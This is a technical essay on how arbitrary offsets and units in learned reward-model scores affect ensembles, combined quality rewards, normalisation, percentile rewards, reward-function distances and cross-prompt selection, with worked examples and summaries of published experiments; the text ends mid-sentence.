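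Taking the minimum score is more cautious than taking the mean, since a response then needs a high score from every model. But changing one model's offset can change which response has the higher minimum. Suppose the first model gives y1 a score of 3 and y2 a score of 1, and the second gives them 0 and 1. The minimum is 0 for y1 and 1 for y2, so y2 ranks higher. If we add 2 to both of the second model's scores, they become 2 and 3. The minimum is then 2 for y1 and 1 for y2, so y1 ranks higher. The mean is 0.5 higher for y1 in both cases.

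Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, another cautious rule, has the same defect. In the example, y1 scores 0 and y2 scores 1 before the shift. After it, y1 scores 2 and y2 still scores 1.

The theorem from welfare economics also applies here, with reward models in place of people. If the models share a unit, have separate zeros and count equally, summing their scores is the only rule that meets the theorem's conditions. Taking the minimum score is again the maximin rule, which requires score levels to be comparable across models.

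However, the mean requires the models' scores to have the same unit. Multiplying the second model's original scores by 4 gives 0 and 4, and the mean then favours y2, by 2.5 to 1.5. In the gender comparison by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, Eurus-RM-7B's gaps were thousands of times as wide as ArmoRM-8B's. If their gaps on other pairs differ as much, averaging the two models' scores would be practically the same as using Eurus alone.

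An early study of ensembles dealt with the offsets directly. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if different reward models choose different offsets, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". They therefore trained with the same kind of penalty as the later *RewardUQ*, on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in a quantity to be maximized, which would push the sum away from zero, but the text makes the intention clear.)

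When a prompt has just one pair of responses, the choice data determine the gap g between their scores, and the penalty pushes the scores towards g/2 and −g/2. Every model in the ensemble therefore has its zero halfway between the same two responses. With three responses and all three pairs in the data, the scores in every pair can sum to zero only if all three scores are zero, so the penalty also narrows the gaps a little.

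A shared convention for setting each model's zero makes the minimum reproducible, but the winner still depends on the convention. In the example, putting each model's zero halfway between the two responses gives y1 and y2 scores of 1 and −1 in the first model and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The minimum is −0.5 for y1 and −1 for y2, so y1 wins. If we instead set y2's score to zero in both models, the scores are 2 and 0 in the first and −1 and 0 in the second, so y2 wins. The minimum is then a response's smallest lead over y2 in any model. A developer who wants a cautious rule can use this version if she has a response for the policy to fall back on when the models disagree.

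Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, by pretraining a language model five times with different random seeds and then fine-tuning each copy five times. The largest had 3 billion parameters. They combined five models at a time for best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and used a larger reward model trained on the same data to judge the responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, responses selected by the mean of five separately pretrained models beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model.

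The choice between mean, median and the cautious rules made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, though on the summaries the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models. Since the preference-trained models all had the penalty, these results don't show how much arbitrary offsets would have hurt the minimum's performance.

No way of combining scores helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded lists and longer summaries.

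### Helpfulness plus harmlessness

Developers also train separate reward models for separate qualities and add up their scores. The offsets don't affect the ranking of responses to the same prompt, since each quality's offset changes all the sums equally. But the relative units can affect it. Suppose y1 scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and y2 scores 0 and 1. Then y1 has the higher sum, 2 to 1. If we multiply the harmlessness scores by 3, y2 has the higher sum, 3 to 2.

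Averages usually give helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w. Even a weight of 0.5 treats one unit of helpfulness as equal to one unit of harmlessness, though the two units may be unrelated. If both reward models satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, equal weights still only equate a unit of log-odds in one quality with a unit of log-odds in the other. If annotators agree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, the gaps between harmlessness scores will be wider and affect the average more, whether or not harmlessness is more important.

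A method from 2024 replaces the raw scores with probabilities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reference response's score. They use its logarithm as the new reward:

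u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The prompt offset cancels because r and r_ref both contain it. Without the reference score, the offset would remain, and an offset of 10 would make all the responses to a prompt look almost equally good because the logistic function flattens out at high scores.

Adding the new rewards for two qualities gives the logarithm of a product of probabilities. If the judgements of the two qualities are independent for any given prompt and response, that product is the probability that the response is good in both respects. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality with one that does so 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Both responses have the same sum of raw scores. The products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the combined new reward is higher for the balanced response.

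The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. In reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best policy multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time and the penalty strength is 1, using raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while using transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01.

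Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 220 million parameters for helpfulness and harmlessness, then compared the sum of transformed rewards with the best weighted sum of raw rewards. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the initial policy's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards produced more wins in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. This measure somewhat favours the method, because the transformation was designed to produce responses that are good on both qualities and a weighted sum lets one quality make up for the other.

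A further experiment, on helpfulness alone, tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to reinforcement learning, as expected if a prompt offset doesn't affect which policy is best. Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores, with zero as the reference for every prompt, did worse than no transformation. Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons, which the experiment can't distinguish. One is that the training choices don't determine where zero falls on each prompt. The other is that a zero that is too high or too low makes the transformation either useless or too strong.

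The method removes the offsets but still depends on the units. Suppose y1 beats its references 95% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness, and y2 beats its references 75% of the time on both. The products are 0.570 and 0.563, so y1 ranks slightly higher. Doubling the harmlessness scores raises 60% to 69% and 75% to 90%, which changes the products to 0.658 and 0.675 and puts y2 first. The method therefore works only if the Bradley–Terry unit is right for both qualities, which a developer can check by testing whether each model's score gaps predict annotators' choices.

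The developer still has to decide how much each quality matters. Wang and colleagues drop the weights, but say the choice of reference plays a similar role. A lower reference for helpfulness makes it easier for a response to count as helpful, so training concentrates on harmlessness. In best-of-N selection, they used the initial policy's median score as the reference for both qualities. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. The best weighted sum for reinforcement learning had also given helpfulness more weight.

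## Centred, standardised and rank-based scores

Developers often normalise reward scores before comparing them across prompts. A statement about normalised scores can be meaningful when the corresponding statement about raw scores is not, but only because it is a different claim. For example, "Q's third response is worth 4.0" fails under SHIFT, whereas "Q's third response scores 0.5 below the average of Q's three responses" is true whatever offset Q has. The second statement is about three responses instead of one, and it can be true even if none of them is good.

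The table gives four common rules. Each compares a response y with K reference responses to the same prompt, whose scores have mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x). Ties count as half.

| Rule | New score | Unchanged under | Newly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference centring | r(x, y) − m(x) | SHIFT | the references' average |
| Standardisation | (r(x, y) − m(x)) / s(x) | SEPARATE UNITS | their average and spread |
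| Percentile | share of a policy's sampled responses that score below y | ORDER ONLY | the policy sampled |
| Win rate | share of fixed reference responses that score below y | ORDER ONLY | the particular responses chosen |

The third column names the widest class that leaves the new score unchanged.

### One constant or one per prompt

Subtracting a mean from reward scores removes prompt offsets only if the mean is computed separately for each prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts, then shifted its scores so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset had a mean of 0. As they describe it, they shifted every score by the same constant, which would leave the prompt offsets in place.

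Subtracting one constant from every score doesn't remove differences in offset between prompts. Take the second responses to P and Q as references. They score 1.0 and 4.5, with a mean of 2.75. Subtracting 2.75 from every score changes these to −1.75 and 1.75, which average zero but are still 3.5 apart. Subtracting each prompt's own reference score makes both 0. The single constant did no harm in Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning, since offsets don't change which policy is best, but it wouldn't make scores comparable between two posts.

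*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the version with one constant per prompt:

r_centred(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)], with y′ drawn from the current policy

According to the guide, the training library TRL implements this with a penalty on non-zero mean rewards. Like the penalties used for ensembles, this penalty only discourages offsets during training, so part of each offset can remain.

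Centring on the current policy also keeps the policy's own average at zero throughout training, so if the raw scores of all its answers rise by 1.0, their centred scores stay the same. A developer who wants to measure progress needs references from a policy that doesn't change.

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a centred score is the average log-odds that people choose the response over a reference response. With all three responses as references, P's centred scores are 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and Q's are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. P's first response now scores higher than Q's third, although its raw score was lower (2.0 against 4.0). This doesn't show that P's first response is better, because Q's three responses could all be excellent and P's all poor.

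Some normalisations remove no arbitrary choice and make the ranking of answers depend on the scores' arbitrary offset. To correct reward models that favour long answers, the same guide suggests dividing the reward by the response's length. Suppose a 100-word answer scores 2.0 and a 200-word answer scores 3.0. Per hundred words, the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, so the short answer wins. Subtracting 1.5 from both raw scores changes these to 0.5 and 0.75, so the long answer wins. When scores are negative, dividing by length gives longer answers an advantage. The guide also suggests estimating the effect of length by regression and subtracting it, which avoids the dependence on the offset if the regression uses differences within prompts.

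### Dividing by the spread

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, standardises reward scores. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each response.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) applies the same formula to robots, and adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are equal. On one set of tasks, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success gets a standardised reward of 2.65 if it is the only one in eight attempts, but 0.38 if seven of the eight succeed. The raw reward is 1 in both cases, and its zero and unit are not arbitrary. After standardisation, the reward measures how well the robot did relative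 to its other attempts instead of whether it succeeded, though this may well be a more useful training signal.

For scores learned from comparisons, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation removes that prompt's unit. The standard deviations are 1.25 for P and 0.41 for Q, so Q's gap of 0.5 between neighbouring responses becomes 1.22, while P's gap of 1.0 between its first two responses becomes 0.80. This correction is sensible if Q's scores are closer together only because annotators were less consistent on Q, but it magnifies a trivial difference if Q's three responses are almost equally good.

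The spread also depends on responses that aren't being compared. Standardised scores favour policy B over policy A by 0.21 on average. If we replace Q's first response, which neither policy gives, with one that scores 10.0, Q's standard deviation rises to 2.72 and A leads by 0.31. The raw scores of A's and B's responses haven't changed.

### The same two policies under each rule

The next table applies the rules to two policies. Policy A gives the first response to prompt P and the third to prompt Q, while policy B gives the second response to both. Each prompt's three responses serve as its reference set unless the row names a different reference set.

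| Rule | Mean for A | Mean for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.00 | 2.75 | A by 0.25 |
| Centred score | 0.42 | 0.17 | A by 0.25 |
| Standardised score | −0.08 | 0.13 | B by 0.21 |
| Percentile | 50% | 50% | tie |
| Win rate against the first response | 25% | 0% | A by 25 points |
| Win rate against the third response | 75% | 100% | B by 25 points |

The variance used to standardise the scores is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of responses, as in the robotics paper. Dividing by one less than the number of responses, which is also common, reduces B's lead to 0.17.

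Raw and centred means agree because centring subtracts the same amount from both policies' scores on each prompt. The percentiles tie because A ranks first and third and B ranks second twice. The last two rows use only the order of the scores, but they have opposite winners. A wins against a strong reference because only its good answer to P gets any credit. B wins against a weak reference because both of its middling answers beat it, while A's answer to Q is also the reference answer and so only ties.

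Which of these results is correct depends on what one wants to know. Centred means suit a developer who wants the average log-odds and has reason to believe the scores share a unit. Percentiles suit a developer who wants to know how often a policy's answer outscores a typical answer. Standardised means require a reason, from outside the formula, to treat one standard deviation on P as equal to one on Q.

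A second version of the win rate averages the predicted probabilities instead of counting wins. With the second response as the reference, A's win on P counts as 73% and its loss on Q as 38%, for an average of 55%, while B gets 50%. This average predicts how often people would choose each policy's answer over the reference. Only SHIFT leaves it unchanged, because calculating it requires scores in the Bradley–Terry unit.

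People can also compare a policy's outputs with reference outputs directly. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred each policy's summaries to the ones written by the Reddit posters. Their policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, and a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. These percentages are calculated without reward scores, so they have no offset or unit, but they do depend on the references. They also found that, on a dataset of news articles, people preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, so a policy could beat such references without being much good.

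### Percentiles as rewards

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, train policies on percentiles. They define the percentile of a response as

C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ · P(r(x, z) = r(x, y)), with z drawn from a reference policy

Applying any increasing function to the scores provably leaves the percentile C unchanged. Each percentile is computed from responses to a single prompt, so the function may differ from prompt to prompt, as ORDER ONLY allows. The average percentile of a policy's responses is its win rate against the reference policy when the reward model's scores decide each comparison. Someone who wants to maximise that win rate should therefore use the percentile itself as the reward.

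Percentiles discard any information about differences between prompts. If no two responses tie, the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whether the policy answers that prompt well or badly. Percentiles also can't distinguish between responses that beat all the references, since they all get 1.

A developer has to estimate the percentile from a sample. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 reference responses per prompt. Their bound gives a 95% probability that, on any one prompt, every response's estimate is within about 14 percentage points of its true percentile. Halving that margin takes four times as many samples.

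They also measured how far scores and ranks diverge. They took ten random prompts from a dataset about helpfulness, scored 100 responses to each with a reward model, and plotted each response's score against its rank. On most prompts the points strayed far from a straight line, by amounts that varied between prompts. They call this miscalibration, a different use of the word from the earlier one, which meant predicting choice frequencies badly. P's scores fit the annotators' choices exactly, yet they become 1, 0.67 and 0 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while the evenly spaced ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0. For one reward model and ten prompts, the measurement shows that the same gap in score can span many ranks on one prompt and few on another, so choosing between scores and percentiles makes a difference on real data.

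Percentiles can also be transformed to suit how the answers will be used. If users will see the best of four answers, a model that is occasionally excellent is more useful than one that is reliably decent. For that case Balashankar and colleagues use exp(10 · C) as the reward, so that rising from the 90th percentile to the 100th adds about 55 times as much reward as rising from the 50th to the 60th. For safety training, where an attacker may try repeatedly and keep the worst answer, they use −exp(−10 · C), which penalises the lowest percentiles most. Because these spacings are based on how the answers will be used, annotators' choices cannot confirm or refute them.

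The reshaped rewards raised best-of-N win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best rival method. Wins were determined using a larger reward model whose scores matched people's choices on about 77% of pairs.

### Stopping at a percentile

Best-of-N selection generates a fixed number of responses, even if the second is already excellent. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) instead generate responses one at a time and stop when another is unlikely to be worth the extra compute. They reject the simpler rule of stopping at the first response above a fixed score, because reward scales vary too much between prompts. When they generated 960 responses to each of 100 prompts and scored them all with the same reward model, the median score differed widely from prompt to prompt.

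Their benchmark is instead κ, the 99th percentile of the scores for the prompt at hand. They convert a response's score v into an "acceptance rate":

AR(v) = min(1, 2 · exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(κ)))

Only v − κ affects the result, so the prompt offset cancels but the unit does not. A response that scores 1.0 below the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 54%, and doubling all the scores would reduce that to 24%. Although κ is a percentile, the acceptance rate also depends on the size of the gap v − κ, so it is unchanged only under SHIFT.

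κ isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it by exponentiating the scores seen so far, fitting an exponential curve to the upper half, and taking the logarithm of the curve's 99th percentile. Adding c to every score multiplies the exponentiated scores by exp(c), which raises the estimate by exactly c, so the offset still cancels. The algorithm stops once the expected gain in acceptance rate from one more response no longer justifies the resources needed to generate it.

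Kalayci and colleagues tested this method on 200 prompts, with four language models and two reward models. At target acceptance rates of 75% and above, it needed 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same rate. This is good evidence that the method saves computation, but the acceptance rate is calculated from the reward model's scores. They interpret this rate as roughly the probability that a user accepts the response. Comparisons between two responses don't support that interpretation, because even when a language model can't answer a prompt, the scores of its responses have a 99th percentile. Finding out what users would accept requires giving them the option to reject every response.

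### Counting wins against anchors

Some reward models produce no scores. A generative reward model, for example, is a language model that reads two responses, usually writes out some reasoning, and names the better one. Reinforcement learning still requires a number for each response. One option is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, but after written reasoning that probability is often close to 0 or 1.

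Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, count wins instead. For each prompt, a fixed policy first writes n responses, which they call anchors. The reward for a new response is

r(x, y) = α · (number of anchors that y beats)

where α is a scaling factor. A second version counts wins against the other responses in the same training group. Both are win rates in all but name, and they use only the direction of each judgement. The value of α makes no difference when GRPO is the training algorithm, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards and α cancels.

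Counting wins does not in general produce rewards whose differences are proportional to differences in quality, although Wang and colleagues argue that it does. If the judgements within a group are consistent and have no ties, the counts are always 0, 1, 2 and so on, so neighbouring responses differ by one win however far apart they are in quality. P's responses get 2, 1 and 0, and so do Q's. With anchors, the difference between two responses is the number of anchors between them, which depends on where the anchors lie. Two responses that beat the same anchors get the same reward even if one is clearly better.

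The method still worked well in the paper's experiments. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, a policy trained on verdict probabilities scored 35.8 and one trained on anchor wins scored 39.4. The paper's headline figure of 41.3 also required taking the majority verdict from eight queries to the reward model for each pair. Eight or sixteen anchors were enough for a substantial gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. So a reward can be useful for training even when its spacing has no basis in people's choices.

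### Distances between reward functions

Normalisation also helps measure how different two reward models are. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's doesn't show this. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward function and a large multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart but rank all policies the same way, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

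Correlation is no more reliable if prompts have different offsets. In the running example, SHIFT allows adding 10 to P's scores. The correlation between the six old scores and the six new ones is then −0.74, although both sets fit every choice equally well.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, solve this by first replacing each reward function with a standard representative of its class. Their distance, EPIC, is for agents that move through a series of states. It treats two reward functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping, the adjustment for each step that cancels along a trajectory. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, and let γ be the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The standard representative is

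C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the analyst chooses. For a language model that gives one response, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and nothing follows. Setting γ to 0 removes two of the three terms in the expectation and leaves

C(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)]

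which is reference centring, with Y as the random reference response. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two centred functions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. Because the correlation ignores a common factor, EPIC's classes in the one-step case are those of COMMON UNIT.

| Change to the running example's scores | Correlation of raw scores | Correlation after centring | EPIC distance |
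|---|---|---|---|
| 10 added to P's scores | −0.74 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Q's scores multiplied by 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The second change keeps the order within each prompt, so best-of-N selection would pick the same responses. But it reverses the order of A's and B's mean scores, and the two functions differ under EPIC.

STARC follows the same plan. To compare two reward functions, its simplest version subtracts from each the average value that a chosen policy obtains, which in the one-step case is that policy's mean score on the prompt. It then divides each function by a single measure of its size and takes the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero if and only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. For single responses, if two reward models rank every policy identically by mean score, one model's scores must equal a·r + c(x),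 where r is the other model's score. Rescaling prompts by different factors always reverses the order of some pair of policies, provided that the scores vary within those prompts.

A small STARC distance also provably limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward function. The loss, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. EPIC has no such guarantee in general. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the matching version of STARC. Those environments had many steps, and part of STARC's advantage comes from how it treats transitions between steps. For single responses, with the same weights and a root-mean-square measure of size, STARC's distance is twice EPIC's.

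Both distances depend on which responses the analyst samples. EPIC as published draws actions from the same distribution in every state, so with a language model it would score tax advice as an answer to a request for a poem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. An analyst can avoid this by sampling responses to each prompt from a policy, and the offsets still cancel. But two reward models that agree on that policy's ordinary answers may disagree on the strange ones a policy produces later in training, in which case the measured distance will be too small.

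## Thresholds and selection across prompts

Developers who filter training data often keep every response that scores above a fixed cutoff, or use pooled selection, which keeps the highest-scoring responses regardless of prompt. Both methods compare scores from different prompts, so the prompt offsets don't cancel.

In the running example, P's responses score 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and Q's score 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0. Suppose people also rated all six responses on a single scale, giving 2, 1 and 0 to P's responses and 4, 3 and 2 to Q's. The table shows the effect of changing Q's offset.

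| Scores | Kept by a cutoff at 3 | Three highest scores | Correlation of scores with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all of Q, none of P | all from Q | 0.94 |
| Q lowered by 3.8 | nothing | two from P, one from Q | 0.57 |
| Q lowered by 10 | nothing | all from P | −0.58 |

All three rows fit the annotators' choices equally well and rank each prompt's responses in the same order. Statements about what a cutoff keeps, which responses a pooled selection contains, or how closely pooled scores agree with ratings therefore fail under SHIFT, and so under all four classes. We can't tell from the annotators' choices whether a cutoff at 3 would keep the good responses.

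In pooled selection, offsets affect only how many responses each prompt contributes. If two of P's responses are selected, they are its two highest-scoring ones, whatever the offsets are. In the example, changing Q's offset can produce any split of the three places between the two prompts.

When two policies answer the same prompts, adding a constant to every score on one prompt doesn't change the difference between the policies' mean scores, but it can change which policy has more responses above a cutoff. Suppose policy A's responses score 2.0 on prompt P and 4.0 on prompt Q, and policy B's score 1.0 and 4.5. With a cutoff of 1.5, both of A's responses pass and only one of B's does. If we add 1 to P's scores and subtract 2.8 from Q's, only one of A's responses passes and both of B's do. A's mean is 0.25 higher in both cases.

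Some filters are unaffected by SHIFT. One keeps every response that scores within 1.0 of the best response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these are the responses that would win at least 27% of comparisons with the best one. But this filter keeps at least one response from every prompt, even a prompt with no good responses. A cutoff at a percentile of each prompt's own scores has the same drawback.

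### The safety cutoff in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), a paper on a family of language models from Meta, describes an early use of a fixed cutoff. The developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. During reinforcement learning, a response whose safety score fell below the cutoff received that score as its reward instead of its helpfulness score.

This kind of rule makes prompt offsets matter even for the choice between two responses to one prompt. In a simplified version with the cutoff at zero, suppose response y1 scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while y2 scores 3 and 2. Both pass the safety cutoff, so their rewards are their helpfulness scores, 5 and 3, and training favours y1. Lowering both safety scores by 1.5 leaves the difference between them unchanged, but they become −0.5 and 0.5. Now y1 fails and its reward is its safety score, −0.5, while y2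 still gets 3, so training favours y2.

A developer can check such a cutoff without knowing the offsets by having people label responses as safe or unsafe and counting the errors on each side of the cutoff. The labels then justify the cutoff for prompts like those tested.

### An argument against comparing prompts

A sceptic might use the failure under SHIFT to argue that reward scores are useless for comparing responses to different prompts:

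1. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it stays the same when we add any c(x) to the scores.
2. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't determine the offsets.
3. Therefore, the scores of a trained reward model contain no information about how responses to different prompts compare.

The first statement is a fact about the formula. The second follows from it, but the third doesn't. Infinitely many offsets for each prompt are consistent with the comparisons, but a trained network has only one, which comes from its pretraining, its initial weights and what it learned from other prompts. That offset could be related to response quality, even though the loss doesn't require it.

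Two chess clubs whose members never play each other are in the same position. If both give newcomers a rating of 1200 and recruit from the same schools, their ratings may be roughly comparable. A few matches between the clubs would test whether they are.

The reply allows a claim such as "people give an average rating of 3.3 to the responses this reward model scores highest." It doesn't justify the claim that annotators' choices show Q's third response to be better than P's first. Like the statistician's conclusion about the vending machine in Lord's story, the claim about ratings describes one device's output. It needs evidence from outside the comparisons, and a second reward model trained on the same choices would need separate evidence.

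### Predicting a prompt's mean reward

If offsets were random numbers, nobody could predict a prompt's mean reward from its text. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the mean reward, although they accept the first two steps of the sceptic's argument and say that it therefore need not be learnable even in principle.

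They took 4,000 prompts, split equally among chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, and sampled 32 responses to each from five language models. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored the responses. For each language model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a prompt's mean score from an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt's text. They fitted it on half of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

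For one reward model, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variance in mean scores, depending on the language model. Part of that came from differences between the four categories, but the formula still explained 19% to 50% of the variance within single categories. The results were less consistent for another reward model, whose mean scores on mathematics prompts were hard to predict for four of the five language models.

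Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they call speculation. Training data usually contain many prompts and few responses to each, so a network may generalise better if it uses one scale for all prompts. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose on almost every prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

Predictable offsets don't necessarily carry information about quality. If a reward model added 5 to every answer about coding, the bonus would be easy to predict from an embedding but wouldn't reflect quality. The paper's practical application doesn't show that the offsets are informative either. It sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward, after allowing for cost. The candidates all answer the same prompt, so the offset cancels, and the method would work equally well with meaningless offsets as long as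 the formula could predict them.

### Offsets that attach to a format

An offset can also cause problems when comparing responses to the same prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model takes the prompt and response together as input, so it can hardly learn an offset that depends on the prompt alone. Suppose every request for a technical article gets a technical article, and every request for an advertisement gets an advertisement. No training pair would then show whether a high offset for the first group belongs to the request or to the format of the response, so the network may attach it to the format.

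A problem arises when a policy answers a request for an advertisement with a technical article. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technical article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15, wrongly ranking the article higher. The order of these scores is meaningful under SHIFT because both belong to the same prompt. Comparisons between an article and an advertisement for the same prompt could have corrected the error.

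Their remedy adds a second output C(x), calculated from the prompt before the network reads the response, and a penalty that pulls both scores in a pair towards it:

(r(x, y1) − C(x))² + (r(x, y2) − C(x))² = ½ · (r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))² + 2 · (m − C(x))²

where m is the mean of the two scores. The last term favours offsets that the network can predict from the prompt alone, which discourages a bonus for format. The term before it penalises wide gaps, whatever C(x) is. In the example, the new reward model gave the advertisement −4.19 and the article −5.76.

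Wang and colleagues then subtract C(x) from the score during reinforcement learning. Like any prompt offset, this can't change which policy is best, although it may make training steadier. Any lasting benefit must come from the changed reward model.

A policy trained with the method scored higher than one trained with an ordinary reward model on a reading test (31.6 against 29.5), but slightly lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks and in two-turn conversations. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 90% to 74%, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints lower its accuracy. Combining the method with a correction for length gave better results, including the highest conversation score of the methods compared.

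### Measuring pooled selection directly

The best way to test the sceptic's conclusion is to select responses across prompts and ask people how good they are. *Poolwise*, a preprint from Warsaw University of Technology, proposes a protocol for this. It takes a pool of responses, each with a reward score and an independent quality label, keeps the highest-scoring fixed share of the pool, and reports the average label of the responses kept. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

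The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Six reward models of similar size scored a pool of 378 prompts with four responses each, and the protocol kept each model's top 30% of the pool, or 454 responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting the responses with the highest ratings would give 3.73. The reward models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

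The experiment then applied reference centring, using twelve responses per prompt from two small language models as the references. Centring did not change the order of responses within any prompt, but it changed which prompts the selected responses came from, and the selections got worse for all six reward models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Change in mean rating | Share of selection replaced | Rating of responses removed | Rating of responses added |
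|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | −0.333 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | −0.264 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | −0.148 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| URM-8B | ratings | −0.150 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | −0.128 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | −0.066 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

The change in the third column is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the last two columns. For the first model, half of the selection changed, and the new responses were rated 0.66 lower, so the average fell by 0.33. Depending on the model, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected responses came from the third of prompts with the highest-rated responses. The average fell at every retention level tested, from 10% to 70%.

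Only the first three rows are relevant to the sceptical argument. For models trained on ratings, the loss constrains the offsets by penalising any difference between a prompt's mean score and its mean rating. The models in the first three rows had no such constraint, but two of them lost more from centring than any model trained on ratings.

Centring alone isn't conclusive, because it also introduces differences in how well the small language models answered each prompt. Two other results are more direct. A predictor that used only information about the prompt, and so couldn't tell the prompt's four responses apart, still selected responses rated 3.02 to 3.15 for the models trained on pairs, well above the 2.83 from random selection. There was also a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 between the mean score of half of a prompt's responses and the mean rating of the other half. The two halves' ratings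 correlated at only 0.38 with each other, so the scores came fairly close to what one could expect. The sceptic's third step is therefore false for these models on this dataset.

The number of responses selected from each prompt also mattered more than their order within it. *Poolwise* calculates the best average rating a selection could reach by changing only how many responses are taken from each prompt, while keeping each reward model's order within prompts. The models fell 0.36 to 0.48 points short of that. Perfecting the order within prompts as well would add only about 0.05 points. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because they treat each annotator's single rating as the truth.

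The test used two more datasets. On summaries of 500 news articles, judged by how much of the essential content they included, centring lowered quality for five of the six reward models, but the drop was clear for only four. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, centring lowered the share of selected responses that complied by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.

### Training with and without prompt means

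*Poolwise* also trained reward models that differed only in what they learned about each prompt's mean. For a prompt with n responses, let r_j be the score of response j, h_j its rating, and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. With bars for averages over the prompt's responses, the usual squared-error loss splits into two parts:

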